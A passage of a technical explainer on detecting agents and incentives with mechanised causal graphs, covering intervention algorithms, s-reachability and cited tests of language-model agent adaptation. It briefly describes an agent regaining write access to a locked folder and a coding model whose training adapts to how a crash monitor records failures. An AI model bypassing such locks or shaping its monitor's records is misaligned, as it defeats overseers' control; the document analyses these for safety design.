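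In another version, the instructions described the change but not how to deal with it, and the models recovered an average of 71.7% of the lost performance. This version is closest to the causal definition, under which a system only has to respond to changes it knows about. The result suggests that much of the difficulty is in discovering and diagnosing the change. For instance, GPT-5.5 and Grok-4.20 both noticed that something was different in about 80% of runs, but GPT-5.5 revised its strategy in 77.5% of runs and Grok-4.20 in only 47.1%. GPT-5.5 also helped to create the altered tasks and judged the transcripts, so the comparison may not be entirely fair.

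These success rates don't directly measure adaptation in the causal sense. An agent that changes its approach has changed its rule, even if it still fails, so a low score doesn't show that its actions are chance nodes. The experiments also tested only single changes in fairly short tasks, and Singh and colleagues warn against generalising to open-ended deployment.

Training can strengthen adaptation within a run. Ordinary reinforcement learning raised the success rate of a small model, Qwen3-8B, from 36.3% to 56.9% on the original tasks, but only from 7.1% to 11.1% on the altered ones. When the researchers replaced half of the training tasks with altered versions, success on new altered tasks rose to 27.6%, while success on the original tasks stayed almost the same. So a designer who has tested one version of a model can't assume the next version will adapt to the same extent.

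Other experiments let agents carry information from one run to the next. *EvoBelief* (2026) describes an agent that learns rules about its environment, tests them and discards those that fail. Its developers placed it in a grid world and switched the keys without warning, so that its rule for opening a door stopped working. The agent went back to experimenting, found a new rule and returned to its earlier success rate. On held-out tests it solved 69.6% of episodes, against 1.3% for a baseline with a frozen model of the world. But the baseline rarely solved the harder tasks even before the switch, so the difference also reflects how well the agent initially learned the hidden rules.

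An agent that improves over several runs may be memorising moves. *Learn2Play Bench* (2026) offers a way to check this with 20 games that have hidden and sometimes perverse rules. In one game, stealing a colleague's lunch helps the player get promoted, while hard work does not. Ten of the games repeat exactly, and the other ten change the visible situation but keep the underlying rule. Improvement in the changing games is better evidence that the agent has learned the effects of its actions than improvement in the repeating games.

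Experience can also make an agent explore less. *Where Should LLM Agents Adapt at Test Time?* (2026) compares in-context learning with weight updates, and reports that both can lead an agent to make fewer queries in a database task. An agent that relies on what it already knows may be slow to discover that the rules have changed. If the agent doesn't respond to an intervention, the experimenter should check whether it encountered evidence of the change.

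### Matching the process to the safety question

The designer can choose which process to count by asking what could change the component's behaviour before the harm in question occurs. Each test should hold the slower processes fixed, so a test of memory, for example, keeps the weights the same.

| Process that counts | Intervention needed | Safety question |
|---|---|---|
| Redesign | Tell the designers that the component's actions will have different effects, and find out whether they would build it differently | What did people build the component to bring about? |
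| Retraining | Change the environment or the reward, train again from the same starting point, and compare the policies | What has training shaped the component to influence? |
| Memory across runs | Keep the change in place for many runs and let stored information carry over | Could the deployed system learn new ways to pursue its goal without retraining? |
| Reasoning within a run | Start with an empty memory, keep the change in place for the whole run, and tell the system or let it find out | Could the system work around an obstacle before anyone reviews the run? |

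A component can be a decision in one row and a chance node in another, so the designer should record which process the label is based on. Consider a recommender that developers trained on clicks and then froze. If it has no memory and can't learn within a run, it passes the retraining test but fails the last two. A designer who draws it as a chance node for that reason will find no incentive to influence users' opinions, even though training may have selected its recommendations for that effect. A designer who labels it a decision because of its training may expect it to respond to a new penalty before anyone has retrained it.

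With a language-model agent, the greater risk is counting only retraining as adaptation and overlooking how the agent can adapt within a run. In an example from Singh and colleagues, a folder has become read-only, and an agent can succeed by restoring its own write access and then finishing the task. They count this as successful adaptation, but if an administrator had locked the folder on purpose, the agent would have bypassed a safeguard.

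## Testing for decision nodes by intervention

After choosing the variables and the process that counts as adaptation, a designer can look for the decisions and utilities by experiment. Kenton and colleagues describe the procedure as two algorithms. Algorithm 1 takes the results of experiments and produces a mechanised causal graph, in which some of the arrows between mechanisms carry the label "terminal". Algorithm 2 uses these terminal edges to mark the decisions and utilities. (Algorithm 3 works in the opposite direction, from a finished game graph to the mechanised graph it implies.)

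### Finding the arrows

Algorithm 1 begins with leave-one-out causal discovery. To check for an arrow from W to V, the experimenter sets every variable except V, then changes only W and sees whether the distribution of V changes. There is an arrow if and only if the distribution differs between some two values of W under some setting of the other variables.

The method works because W can affect V only directly while the experimenter holds the variables between them fixed. It also works with loops, such as the one between the worker's and the firm's decision rules in the job market, because setting all but one of a loop's variables breaks the loop.

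The procedure covers mechanisms as well as object-level variables. The experimenter measures the mechanism D̃ by counting how often the mouse goes right once it has stopped learning. Kenton and colleagues note that an exact measurement would take infinitely many runs.

Algorithm 1 then checks that each object-level variable has an arrow from its own mechanism and from no other mechanism, and that no arrow runs from an object-level variable to a mechanism. It therefore reports an error if a component revises its rule because of a single event within a run.

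Because the experimenter can also set decision rules, the method finds even information edges that an agent isn't using. Suppose the firm's hiring system receives each worker's education but currently hires everybody. Changing a worker's education then has no effect on the decision. If the experimenter gives the system the rule "hire only graduates", changing a worker's education can change the decision, which reveals the edge.

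### Telling goals from means

The mouse's rule responds to both the ice and the cheese, but only the cheese is a goal. To separate the two, the experimenter needs to disconnect a variable from its effects. Kenton and colleagues do this with a structural mechanism intervention, which is a lasting change to a variable's rule that makes the variable ignore its object-level parents. In symbols, where pa stands for the values of V's parents,

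P(v | pa, do(Ṽ = ṽ)) = P(v | do(Ṽ = ṽ)).

For example, the experimenter can remove X's effect on U by giving the mouse cheese in a random 70% of runs, no matter where the mouse ends up. The change has to last long enough for the mouse to learn about it.

An arrow W̃ → Ṽ is terminal if it passes two checks:

- The own-sake check cuts W's children off from W. The arrow passes if Ṽ still responds to W̃ under at least one such cut, which means that W matters for more than its effects on other variables.
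- The consequences check cuts V's children off from V. The arrow passes if Ṽ stops responding to W̃ under every such cut, which means that the component was responding because of what its output brings about.

The frozen policy that walks towards any cheese it sees fails the consequences check because it still turns towards the cheese when its moves have no effect.

For every terminal edge W̃ → Ṽ, Algorithm 2 marks V as a decision and W as a utility. It leaves all other variables as chance nodes. It then groups the decisions and utilities that terminal edges connect, and treats each group as one agent. If there are no terminal edges, it finds no agents. In an example from Kenton and colleagues, a chain X → Y → Z has no arrows between its mechanisms, so the output is an ordinary causal graph.

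### The mouse in numbers

Let p be the probability that the mouse ends up on the side it chose, and q the probability that the cheese is on the right. If the mouse goes right, it gets the cheese with probability

pq + (1 − p)(1 − q).

Here pq covers the runs in which it reaches the right-hand square and the cheese is there, and (1 − p)(1 − q) covers those in which it slips to the left and the cheese happens to be there too. Going left succeeds in all the remaining cases. The advantage of going right over going left is therefore

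(2p − 1)(2q − 1),

and the best choice changes only when this expression changes sign.

| p | q | Success going right | Success going left | Best choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.75 | 0.9 | 0.70 | 0.30 | Right |
| 0.75 | 0.1 | 0.30 | 0.70 | Left |
| 0.25 | 0.9 | 0.30 | 0.70 | Left |
| 0.6 | 0.9 | 0.58 | 0.42 | Right |
| 0.25 | 0.1 | 0.70 | 0.30 | Right |

Moving the cheese (q = 0.1) and making the ice much worse (p = 0.25) each reverse the mouse's choice, so Algorithm 1 draws the arrows Ũ → D̃ and X̃ → D̃.

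Making the ice a little worse (p = 0.6) lowers the mouse's chance of success from 0.70 to 0.58, but going right is still the better choice. An experimenter who tried only this change would see no response and might wrongly conclude that the mouse is not an agent. Algorithm 1 avoids this mistake by testing every value of p. An experimenter who can try only a few changes should first work out which ones would make a different choice optimal.

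The last row of the table shows why the other variables must stay fixed. If the experimenter changes the ice and the cheese together, the two reversals cancel out and the mouse keeps going right. The values at which the other variables are fixed also matter. If the cheese is equally likely to be on either side (q = 0.5), the mouse succeeds half the time whatever it does, so no change to the ice gives it a reason to change its rule.

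The experimenter now has two arrows into D̃ and must find out which is terminal. To check X̃ → D̃, they use the 70% lottery to make U independent of X, then change p from 0.75 to 0.25. The mouse gets cheese in 70% of runs on either kind of ice and with either choice, so it has no reason to switch. The arrow fails the own-sake check, so the mouse cares about its position only as a way to get cheese.

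U has no children, so the arrow Ũ → D̃ passes the own-sake check automatically. For the consequences check, the experimenter cuts X off from D by placing the mouse in the right-hand square in 75% of runs, whichever way it chose to go. When q falls from 0.9 to 0.1, the mouse's success rate falls from 0.70 to 0.30 for both choices. The mouse again has no reason to switch, so the arrow disappears and is therefore terminal. Algorithm 2 then marks D as a decision, U as a utility and X as a chance node, which matches the original diagram.

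### What Theorem 1 assumes and proves

Theorem 1 concerns a system that already has a correct game graph, which the experimenter doesn't know. It states that running Algorithm 1 and then Algorithm 2 recovers this graph, including the arrows, the labels and the division into agents, if five assumptions hold:

1. Each agent has at least one decision and one utility, its decisions and utilities form a single connected group in which the decisions lead to the utilities, and no two agents' groups are connected. (Two agents that share a utility break this assumption, for example.)
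2. After any change to the mechanisms, every agent adopts a rule that is a best response in every situation it could face, including situations that don't arise in normal play. Game theorists call the result a subgame perfect equilibrium.
3. When several rules are equally good, an agent always picks between them in the same order of preference, so it never switches without a reason.
4. Only decisions have mechanisms with terminal edges coming into them.
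5. The experimenter can make any variable depend on its parents in any deterministic way, and the agents can learn of the change.

Kenton and colleagues also assume that the model has exactly one solution under every intervention, even when the mechanisms form loops. This assumption is restrictive because games often have several equilibria. Leave-one-out discovery partly avoids the problem, because only one rule can respond in each experiment and Assumption 3 breaks any ties.

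The proof that the procedure finds every decision describes an experiment that would reveal each one. The experiment involves a decision D and a utility U at the end of a path from D. Assumption 5 lets the experimenter make every variable on the path copy the one before it, so that U is 1 if D is 1 and 0 if D is 0. By Assumption 2, the agent chooses 1. The experimenter then reverses the rule for U, and the agent switches to 0. Next, the experimenter cuts D off from its children. All the agent's options are now equally good, so by Assumption 3 it stops responding to the rule for U, and the edge Ũ → D̃ is terminal.

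For the mouse, this experiment means removing the ice and putting the cheese always on the right, then always on the left. If the mouse then chooses the wrong side, it gets no cheese, whereas with the original ice and cheese the wrong choice lowers its chance of success by 0.40. The proof therefore suggests making the consequences of the component's output as clear-cut as possible before reversing them.

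A similar argument shows that the procedure never mislabels a variable as a utility. Suppose W is not a utility. Once the experimenter has cut W off from its children and fixed the other mechanisms, changing W's mechanism can't affect any agent's expected utility. By Assumptions 2 and 3, no decision rule responds, so W̃ has no outgoing terminal edge.

The proof that no chance node receives the decision label is much weaker, because it rests on Assumption 4. A variable receives this label if its mechanism has an incoming terminal edge, and under Assumption 4 only decisions have such edges. This is a substantive condition when the game's decisions are known in advance. But the designer of a new system has no independent list of decisions to compare with the results, so accepting Assumption 4 amounts to accepting the test as the definition of a decision.

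Kenton and colleagues call Assumption 1 restrictive and the others more benign. That may be right for a theorist who wants to cover as many games as possible, but Assumptions 2, 3 and 5 look harder to satisfy when testing real software. A language model doesn't always find the best response, and nobody can make a user's opinions depend on a recommender's posts in any way they like.

### Finding every decision, with some false positives

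A designer who can't meet all five assumptions can still rely on a weaker guarantee. According to Kenton and colleagues, Algorithm 2 marks a true decision as a decision if four conditions hold:

- the diagram includes the utility, or some variable on the path from the decision to the utility;
- that variable matters enough to the agent to shape its behaviour;
- the experimenter can make changes to mechanisms that alter the agent's best policy for controlling that variable;
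- the experimenter makes these changes in a way that the agent can respond to.

These conditions don't require all agents to play best responses in every situation, nor do they require the experimenter to control every rule completely. The drawback is that the procedure may also mark variables that are not decisions.

The test can miss a decision if the variable matters too little to change the agent's choice. Suppose the right-hand square also contains a nest, and reaching it is worth twice as much to the mouse as the cheese. With the cheese mostly on the left (q = 0.1), going right is worth 0.30 + 2 × 0.75 = 1.80 on average, while going left is worth 0.70 + 2 × 0.25 = 1.20. The mouse goes right wherever the cheese is, so moving the cheese doesn't show that the mouse wants it. The experimenter would have to remove the nest first. Similarly, if developers train a model mainly to pass tests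 and slightly to write short code, changing the length penalty may not affect what it writes until they hold the test results constant.

In a safety analysis, missing a decision is more dangerous than marking a chance node as a decision. If the procedure misses a decision, the diagram leaves out every incentive that starts from it. If it marks a chance node as a decision, the designer may waste effort looking for an incentive that doesn't exist. The weaker guarantee covers the more serious error as long as all four conditions hold, so the designer should check those conditions before drawing a component that shows no response as a chance node.

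### The number of experiments

The mouse example has three object-level variables and three mechanism variables, which form 6 × 5 = 30 ordered pairs. Leave-one-out discovery tests each pair over the settings of the other four variables. If every variable had only two settings, each pair would need 2⁴ = 16 comparisons, or 480 in total. Some comparisons share experiments, so these would take 192 distinct experiments (six choices of the variable to leave out, times 2⁵ settings of the rest). The ice can have any degree of slipperiness, so 192 is an underestimate. The own-sake and consequences checks also need experiments with structural settings.

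If each of N variables has two settings, the test requires N(N − 1) × 2^(N−2) comparisons. For a diagram with ten object-level variables, N = 20, so there are 380 ordered pairs and about 100 million comparisons.

Zac Kenton, in a comment on the forum post he wrote with colleagues, estimated that the running time grows in proportion to N², though he said he had not considered the question in great detail. For N = 20 this gives about 400, which is close to the number of pairs but doesn't count the settings of the other variables. The search for an arrow can stop as soon as one comparison shows a difference, so arrows that exist may take few comparisons to find. The experimenter has to go through all the settings to show that an arrow doesn't exist, and in most diagrams most pairs have no arrow.

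Kenton and colleagues mention that faster methods exist but usually need stronger assumptions. For graphs without loops, *On the Number of Experiments Sufficient and in the Worst Case Necessary* (2012) proves that log₂(N) + 1 experiments, rounded down, are enough for N variables if the experimenter can set many of them at random at once. Ten object-level variables would need only four experiments, or seven if the experimenter can set no more than two variables at a time.

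Mechanisms can form loops, which can require more and larger experiments. *A Unified Experiment Design Approach for Cyclic and Acyclic Causal Models* (2022) considers groups of variables in which each one influences all the others, directly or through a chain. If the largest such group has c variables, in the worst case the experimenter needs at least c experiments, and at least one must set c − 1 or more variables at once. For a system of agents that all respond to one another, this means fixing the rules of all but one of them, as leave-one-out discovery does. Both papers count experiments, not the runs each experiment needs.

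Kenton himself suggests using a coarser diagram with fewer variables. Reducing ten object-level variables to five lowers the count from about 100 million comparisons to 23,040. He has no results on how this affects the labels. He expects that a coarser diagram would still show whether any agency is present, but that the number of agents and the variables marked as decisions and utilities could change. The abstract of the journal version, republished in *Discovering Agents (Abstract Reprint)* (Kenton, Kumar and colleagues, 2024), is similarly cautious. It claims an algorithm for discovering "the presence of agents", whereas the original abstract claimed one for discovering agents.

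A designer rarely needs to discover the whole graph, because they usually know how the pieces fit together and want to test one component. For the mouse, seven settings are enough: the original arrangement, the moved cheese, the changed ice, and two settings under each of the two cuts. This shortcut assumes that the ice and the cheese don't respond to anything, which is a safe assumption for them but may not be for another trained model. It also tests only one version of each cut, so it gives less complete evidence that a response disappears than Algorithm 1 requires.

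The compute needed to test those seven settings depends on which process counts as adaptation. If only retraining counts, each setting needs its own training run, which is practical for a small policy but not for a large language model. If reasoning within a run counts, each setting needs only a batch of runs with the same model.

### Noise and imperfect responses

Another objection, which the figures for the mouse support, is that causal discovery works poorly in practice, especially with noisy data and many variables. Algorithm 1 adds an arrow whenever two distributions differ at all, but two finite samples almost always differ slightly, so the experimenter needs a statistical test. If there is no arrow between two variables, and each of the 16 comparisons for that pair has an independent 5% chance of a false alarm, the probability of at least one false alarm is 1 − 0.95¹⁶, or about 56%.

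A false alarm can cause opposite errors at different stages of the procedure. During the search for edges or the own-sake check, it may add an edge that isn't real. During the consequences check, it removes a real terminal edge, because the definition requires the response to disappear under every cut. One unlucky sample can therefore lead the experimenter to mislabel a decision node as a chance node.

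Stricter statistical tests fix much of this if the response is large. The experimenter can keep the risk of any false alarm across all 480 comparisons below 5% by allowing each comparison a risk of about 0.01%. Even then, roughly 50 runs per setting would usually be enough to distinguish a mouse that goes right 75% of the time from one that goes right 25% of the time. Noise is manageable for a targeted test with a strong intervention, but it remains a serious problem for a search through millions of comparisons, especially when some responses are weak.

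The test only requires a component's rule to change, and a component can change its rule without finding the best one. This is the reply to a related objection, that real components don't play best responses, so Assumption 2 is false and the theorem doesn't apply to them. *Robust agents learn causal world models* similarly treats an agent as a system that adapts, and replaces exact optimality with a limit on regret, which is how far the agent falls short of the best possible result. It proves that if this limit is tight enough across many changes to the environment, an observer can reconstruct the environment's causal structure from the agent's policies. This result differs from Theorem 1, but it suggests that causal conclusions don't depend on perfect play.

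The test can detect an imperfect mouse's response if the wrong choice lowers its success rate enough. Suppose the mouse's success rate is always within 0.1 of the best possible. Under the original arrangement, choosing left lowers that rate by 0.40, so the mouse must go right at least 75% of the time. After the cheese moves to the left, the mouse must go left at least 75% of the time, and the experimenter will see the change. A weaker experiment might compare p = 0.6 with p = 0.4, where the wrong choice lowers the rate by only 0.16. The mouse then needs to pick the better side only 37.5% of the time, so it could choose at random in both cases and show no response.

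Some failures are harder to fix with a stronger intervention. A component may not detect the change, as happened with many of the language-model agents that Singh and colleagues tested. The experimenter can reduce this risk by describing the change to the component. An experimenter who measures too early may also mistake slow adaptation for no adaptation, because the algorithms treat each rule as already settled and include no learning period.

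The opposite problem is a component that changes its rule without a reason, which breaks Assumption 3. A language model's output often varies with details of the prompt that don't affect the task. If the experimenter moves the cheese and says so in the prompt, the model may act differently even when its actions have no effect on what it gets. Under the strict definition, that response removes the terminal edge. It would be sensible to compare the size of the response with and without the cut. If the model reverses its choice in 60% of runs when its actions matter and in 3% when they don't, most of the response depends on the consequences of its actions.

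Algorithm 1 doesn't make this comparison because it only records whether a response exists. *Measuring Goal-Directedness* (2024), which Matt MacDermott worked on after contributing to *Discovering Agents*, criticises this all-or-nothing approach and proposes a numerical measure instead. It also objects that the result can depend on whether the modeller labels some variables as mechanisms, even when the causal model is the same. In an example with the same causal structure as the mouse, the procedure finds an agent with these labels and none without them. This is a fair criticism of the definition, but a designer can limit the problem by fixing the labels before seeing any results.

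### Whether anyone has used the algorithms

As of 2026, no one appears to have published results from running Algorithms 1 and 2 on a real AI system, although obscure or unpublished cases may exist. In each of their examples, Kenton and colleagues specify the system and work out by reasoning how the agents would respond, rather than running the algorithms as experiments. They say the algorithms could eventually help infer game graphs automatically where experiments are easy to run, such as in software simulations.

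*Measuring Goal-Directedness* describes the procedure as "theoretical rather than something that can be applied in practice". This seems right for discovering the structure of an unknown system with many variables, but it is too pessimistic for targeted tests in small simulations. A researcher could train a simple learning algorithm under each of the mouse's seven settings with little compute. This would show whether the checks work with finite data and imperfect learners, which the theorem doesn't cover.

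Tom Everitt has a different answer to the objection that the test is impractical. After a reader pointed out how often the paper refers to experiments and real systems, he conceded that he had gone slightly too far in calling practical algorithms almost irrelevant. He thinks it is important that causal experiments can detect agents in principle, but he doesn't expect an algorithm that lists every agent in an environment, at least not yet. He thinks an experiment that is possible in principle gives people a clear standard for reasoning about a system, which often helps even if they can't run it.

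In the actor–critic dispute, for example, someone who says the actor only carries out the critic's advice has to predict what the actor would do if the rules around it changed. The developers know enough about the actor's training to make that prediction. But developers often can't predict how a large language model would respond to such a change, so imagining the experiment gives them little evidence about which label is correct.

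## Checking a proposed diagram before the system is built

Before a system is built, a designer has only a diagram and a development plan. The designer can work out from the diagram which decision rules would respond to which other mechanisms, then check whether the planned training or prompting would produce those responses. If it wouldn't, either a label in the diagram or the plan needs to change.

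### Which mechanisms matter to a decision

In 2003, Daphne Koller and Brian Milch asked which other decision rules a player needs to know to choose their own. They call one rule strategically relevant to another if changing the first can make the best choice for the second no longer best. Hammond and colleagues extend the idea from decision rules to the mechanisms of all variables.

Strategic relevance depends on probabilities and payoffs, but Koller and Milch's test, s-reachability, uses only the arrows to check whether it is possible. Suppose an agent has made its observations and is considering one of its options. If learning more about the mechanism of V could change the utility it expects, V is s-reachable from the decision. The graphical test for a variable V and a decision D has three steps:

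1. Add a new parent V̂ with an arrow to V, to represent a change in V's mechanism.
2. Treat D and its parents as known.
3. Look for an open path, in any direction along the arrows, from V̂ to a utility that belongs to the same agent and lies downstream of D.

A known variable closes a path that runs straight through it or branches out from it. If two arrows on the path meet head to head at a variable, that variable closes the path unless it or one of its descendants is known.

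In the mouse example, the paths X̂ → X → U and Û → U are both open, so the ice and the cheese can both affect the mouse's rule. The pattern is less obvious in the job market example. Let T be the worker's temperament, E the worker's education, J the firm's job offer, and U_W and U_F the worker's and firm's payoffs. The arrows among the first three are T → E → J. T, E and J all point to U_W, while only T and J point to U_F.

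| Decision | Mechanism that might matter | Path from the added parent | Does it matter? |
|---|---|---|---|
| E (worker) | T | Closed at T, which the worker knows | No |
| E (worker) | J | Ĵ → J → U_W | Yes |
| E (worker) | U_W | Û_W → U_W | Yes |
| E (worker) | U_F | Closed at U_F, where arrows meet | No |
| J (firm) | T | T̂ → T → U_F | Yes |
| J (firm) | E | Ê → E ← T → U_F | Yes |
| J (firm) | U_F | Û_F → U_F | Yes |
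| J (firm) | U_W | Closed at U_W, where arrows meet | No |

Workers know their own temperament, so once they know the firm's hiring rule, the share of hard workers in the population makes no difference to them. It does matter to the firm, which can't see temperament. How workers decide whether to study also matters to the firm, because it sees their education. If only hard workers study, a degree identifies them, but if everybody studies, a degree doesn't help the firm tell who works hard.

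The test works because the best rule for D depends only on the expected utility of each option d given the observations pa,

Σ_u P(u | d, pa) · u.

If there is no open path, this sum is the same whatever mechanism V has, so the agent has no reason to change its rule. An open path shows only that V's mechanism matters for some probabilities and utilities, which may not include those of the planned system.

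### Algorithm 3 and what it can't recover

Algorithm 3, from Kenton and colleagues, applies the test to a whole game diagram:

1. Give every variable a mechanism, with an arrow from the mechanism to the variable.
2. For each decision D and every other variable V, add the arrow Ṽ → D̃ if V is s-reachable from D.
3. Label that arrow terminal if V is a utility of the agent that makes decision D, and a directed path runs from D to V without passing through another of that agent's utilities.

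For the job market, this gives five arrows between mechanisms, of which Ũ_W → Ẽ and Ũ_F → J̃ are terminal. A diagram with N variables and k decisions needs k(N − 1) tests, so the job market needs 8, and a diagram with ten variables and two decisions needs 18. Discovering an unknown ten-variable graph by experiment could take about 100 million comparisons.

If the five assumptions of Theorem 1 hold, a designer who runs Algorithm 3 on a game diagram and then Algorithm 2 on the result gets the original diagram back, including its labels and its division into agents (Theorem 2). This shows that the conversion loses no information, but not that the diagram describes the system correctly. The mistaken actor–critic diagram, with the critic as the only decision-maker, would also come back unchanged.

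Theorem 3 covers the opposite round trip, from a mechanised graph to a game diagram and back. It guarantees that the round trip recovers the original graph if the graph comes from a game that satisfies the same five assumptions, and if every mechanism with an incoming arrow from another mechanism also has an incoming terminal arrow. The second condition is necessary because Algorithm 3 draws arrows between mechanisms only when they lead into decision rules. A game diagram cannot show that any other kind of mechanism responds to another mechanism.

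For example, suppose somebody slides the cheese into place across the same ice that the mouse walks on. Making the ice worse (p falls from 0.75 to 0.25) then also moves the cheese from mostly right to mostly left (q falls from 0.9 to 0.1). The two changes cancel out, so the mouse should keep going right. The true mechanised graph has an arrow X̃ → Ũ, but the game diagram is still D → X → U, and Algorithm 3 recovers only the two arrows into D̃. A designer who relies on the recovered graph would wrongly expect the mouse to start going left.

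### Different assumptions about how agents choose

Algorithm 3 assumes that agents choose the best option in every situation they could face, including situations that never arise. Few real components do this. In the mechanised games of Hammond and colleagues, the modeller can make a weaker assumption by changing the rationality relation, the list of rules an agent might adopt given the other mechanisms.

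In these games, the mechanism of a chance or utility variable is a parameter node, Θ_V. It has a fixed value that all the agents know, and no arrows lead into it. A decision-rule node, Π_D, can have an arrow from any other mechanism, but the modeller removes every arrow whose source makes no difference to the list.

To decide which arrows to remove, the modeller identifies the probabilities that determine whether a rule is on the list. For an agent that must choose well in every situation, these are the probabilities of each utility given the decision and the observations, so s-reachability is the right test. An agent that plays an ordinary best response only has to do as well as possible on average, so how often each situation arises also matters.

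In the job market, the weaker assumption adds a sixth arrow, T̃ → Ẽ. If the whole population is hard-working, the worker's rule can prescribe any action for lazy people without lowering the average payoff. Once some people are lazy, a bad action for them lowers that average, so the rule may no longer be a best response.

The effect is larger for an agent that settles for a good-enough average. Suppose the firm hires everybody, so a degree is a waste of effort. A rule that sends only lazy people to university causes a loss of 2 for each of them, so the average loss is 0.1 if 5% of the population is lazy and 1 if half of it is. An agent that tolerates an average loss of 0.2 would accept the rule in the first population but not in the second.

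Trained models resemble this agent, because training does little to shape how a model handles inputs that are rare in its training data. A designer should therefore usually draw an arrow from the distribution of a model's inputs to its policy, even if the s-reachability test finds none. Weaker rationality can thus add arrows, but it can also remove them, since an agent that acts at random regardless of circumstances has no arrows into its rule.

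Even with a rationality relation, a diagram may not predict a single outcome. If half the applicants are hard-working and both sides play best responses, the job market has three kinds of equilibrium. The worker's average payoff is 5 if nobody studies, 4 if half of the hard workers and none of the lazy ones study, and 3.5 if everybody does. Hammond and colleagues therefore answer each question about a game with a set of values covering all the equilibria. Mishra and colleagues point to PyCID, a Python library from 2021, for finding equilibria, but designers should check that it is still maintained before relying on it.

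### When to trust the incentives in a diagram

In a mechanised game, no arrow can point into a parameter node, so the definition excludes the arrow from the ice to the cheese. Kenton and colleagues allow such arrows and conclude that they make game diagrams unreliable. They say a designer can trust a graphical analysis of incentives only if no mechanism other than a decision rule has an incoming arrow.

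In one plan to train a coding model, the model writes code (D), a test suite scores the code (U), and a monitor logs crashes after release (B). The game diagram has the arrows D → U and D → B. No path runs from D through B to U, so the diagram shows no incentive for the model to influence the crash log.

Now suppose that before each new training run, the developers plan to rebuild the test suite from the crashes in the log. This adds an arrow B̃ → Ũ, which completes the chain B̃ → Ũ → D̃. If the monitor stopped recording a certain type of failure, the next test suite would not cover it, and training would no longer discourage code that fails in that way. The policy adapts to how the monitor records the model's mistakes, even though the game diagram doesn't show this connection. Kenton and colleagues found this pattern in a recommender that earlier work had called safe. If the developers instead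 wrote the tests once and never changed them, the chain would not exist, but the game diagram would be the same.

The rule seems slightly too strict, because an arrow into a mechanism that no decision rule depends on, directly or indirectly, can't affect any policy. But a designer has to draw the mechanisms to find out whether an arrow is harmless, so the rule is still a sensible default.

Many methods in causal machine learning assume the principle of independent causal mechanisms, which holds that mechanisms don't respond to one another and that knowing one gives no information about the others. Agents violate both parts. The second part fails for the mouse, for example, because anyone who knows its decision rule can guess where the cheese usually is. Kenton and colleagues conclude that the principle fails for decision rules and for any mechanism that is strategically relevant to them.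 They expect this to limit the principle's use with sociological data and with data from reinforcement learning agents during training.

The rule for trusting incentives allows decision rules to respond to other mechanisms, but requires every other mechanism to stay the same when something else changes. This is stricter than Assumption 4 of Theorem 1, which only forbids terminal arrows into the mechanisms of non-decision variables. The arrow from the crash log to the test suite is not terminal, because the developers would rebuild the suite the same way even if the score had no further effects. A system can therefore satisfy all five assumptions and have a correctly labelled game diagram that still gives the wrong answer about incentives.

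### Which agents can adapt to a change

An arrow into a decision rule also assumes that the agent can learn of changes to the variable the arrow comes from. Mishra and colleagues break every intervention on a causal game into four basic operations: changing how an object-level variable gets its value, changing a mechanism, adding an object-level variable and removing one. The analyst predicts the result by applying the operations in stages, because some agents may not see all of them. At each stage, the analyst solves the game and fixes the policies of the agents that will not see any later changes.

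A version of the prisoner's dilemma shows how a change can backfire when only one agent knows about it. Alice and Bob normally both defect and spend two years each in prison. If one cooperates while the other defects, the cooperator gets five years and the defector goes free. A designer reduces the sentence for mutual cooperation from one year each to nothing, but tells only Alice. From her point of view, mutual cooperation is now an equilibrium too. If she chooses at random between cooperating and defecting while Bob continues to defect, their expected total prison time rises from 4 years to 4.5. A designer who adds a reward for cooperation between two AI components could get a similar result by retraining only one of them.

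Changing what an agent observes can also remove arrows between mechanisms. If the firm's hiring system no longer receives the worker's education, the path Ê → E ← T → U_F closes, and the firm's best rule no longer depends on the worker's. Designers should therefore repeat Algorithm 3 whenever they change a component's inputs.

### A procedure for the designer

These methods can be combined into a check of a proposed diagram:

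1. Draw the game diagram, and make sure that a directed path leads from each decision to a utility of the same agent. Otherwise, Algorithm 3 may give the decision no terminal arrow.
2. Derive the arrows between mechanisms with Algorithm 3. Add arrows from the distribution of a component's inputs if its training rewards only average performance.
3. For each arrow, find the part of the plan that would create it, and note whether that is redesign, retraining, memory or reasoning within a run. For Ũ → D̃ in the coding example, ask whether a different test suite would lead to different code. It would if the developers train the model on its test score. It wouldn't if they use a finished model, leave the tests out of its prompt and give it no feedback.
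4. Look for arrows that the plan would create but the diagram doesn't imply. Likely sources include scripts that rebuild tests, training data or prompts from the results of earlier runs.
5. Correct the diagram or the plan, then repeat the derivation until the two agree.

The correction depends on the type of disagreement:

- If the plan would create no terminal arrow into a supposed decision, first check whether the component serves a different utility. The finished coding model may ignore the tests but still adapt its code to what the user asked for. If no utility fits, relabel the decision as a chance node.
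- If a supposed chance node's mechanism would respond to another mechanism because of the consequences of its own output, relabel the node as a decision and identify its utility.
- If a non-decision mechanism would respond for any other reason, as the test suite does, keep the label. Either change the plan to remove the dependence, or trace the chains into each decision rule in the mechanised graph before drawing conclusions about incentives.
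- If only a non-terminal arrow is missing, keep the decision label and record which changes the component can't learn about.

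## Classifying critics, language-model components and tools

In the actor–critic system, Kenton and colleagues give each component its own utility. The critic's output Q is a list of its reward estimates, one for each action. The actor picks an action A, and its utility is the critic's number for that action:

Y = Q(A).

The critic does best when this number matches the actual reward R, which depends on the state S that the action leads to:

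W = −(R − Y)².

### Which rules respond to which

Suppose an experimenter changes how the state depends on the action (S̃). This changes which estimates are accurate, so the critic's rule Q̃ responds. The response disappears if the reward no longer depends on the state, so the arrow S̃ → Q̃ is not terminal. If the critic's rule is held fixed, the actor's rule Ã does not respond to S̃, because the state has no effect on Y. The change therefore reaches the actor only through the chain S̃ → Q̃ → Ã.

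Algorithm 3 gives the remaining arrows. The critic's rule depends on the mechanisms of all five other variables, while the actor's rule depends only on the critic's rule and on the mechanism of Y. Two of these arrows, W̃ → Q̃ and Ỹ → Ã, are terminal, so Algorithm 2 marks Q as a decision with utility W and A as a decision with utility Y.

An experiment can counter the claim that the actor only carries out the critic's advice. If we reverse the scoring so that the actor does best by picking the action with the lowest estimate, and then retrain it, it will learn to pick that action. If we then give the actor the same score whatever it picks, it has no incentive to respond to the scoring rule.

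The diagram behind Paul Christiano's objection marks the actor's node, A, as a chance node and has no arrow to it from the critic's decision, Q. The only path from Q to the critic's utility is therefore Q → Y → W. Adding the arrow would create the path Q → A → S → R → W, which runs through the state and the reward, and the diagram would then admit an incentive for the critic to influence them. The actor does depend on the critic, but only through the arrow Q̃ → Ã between their rules, which a game diagram doesn't show. So the mistaken diagram has a chance node whose mechanism responds to another mechanism, and a designer can't trust the incentives in such a diagram.

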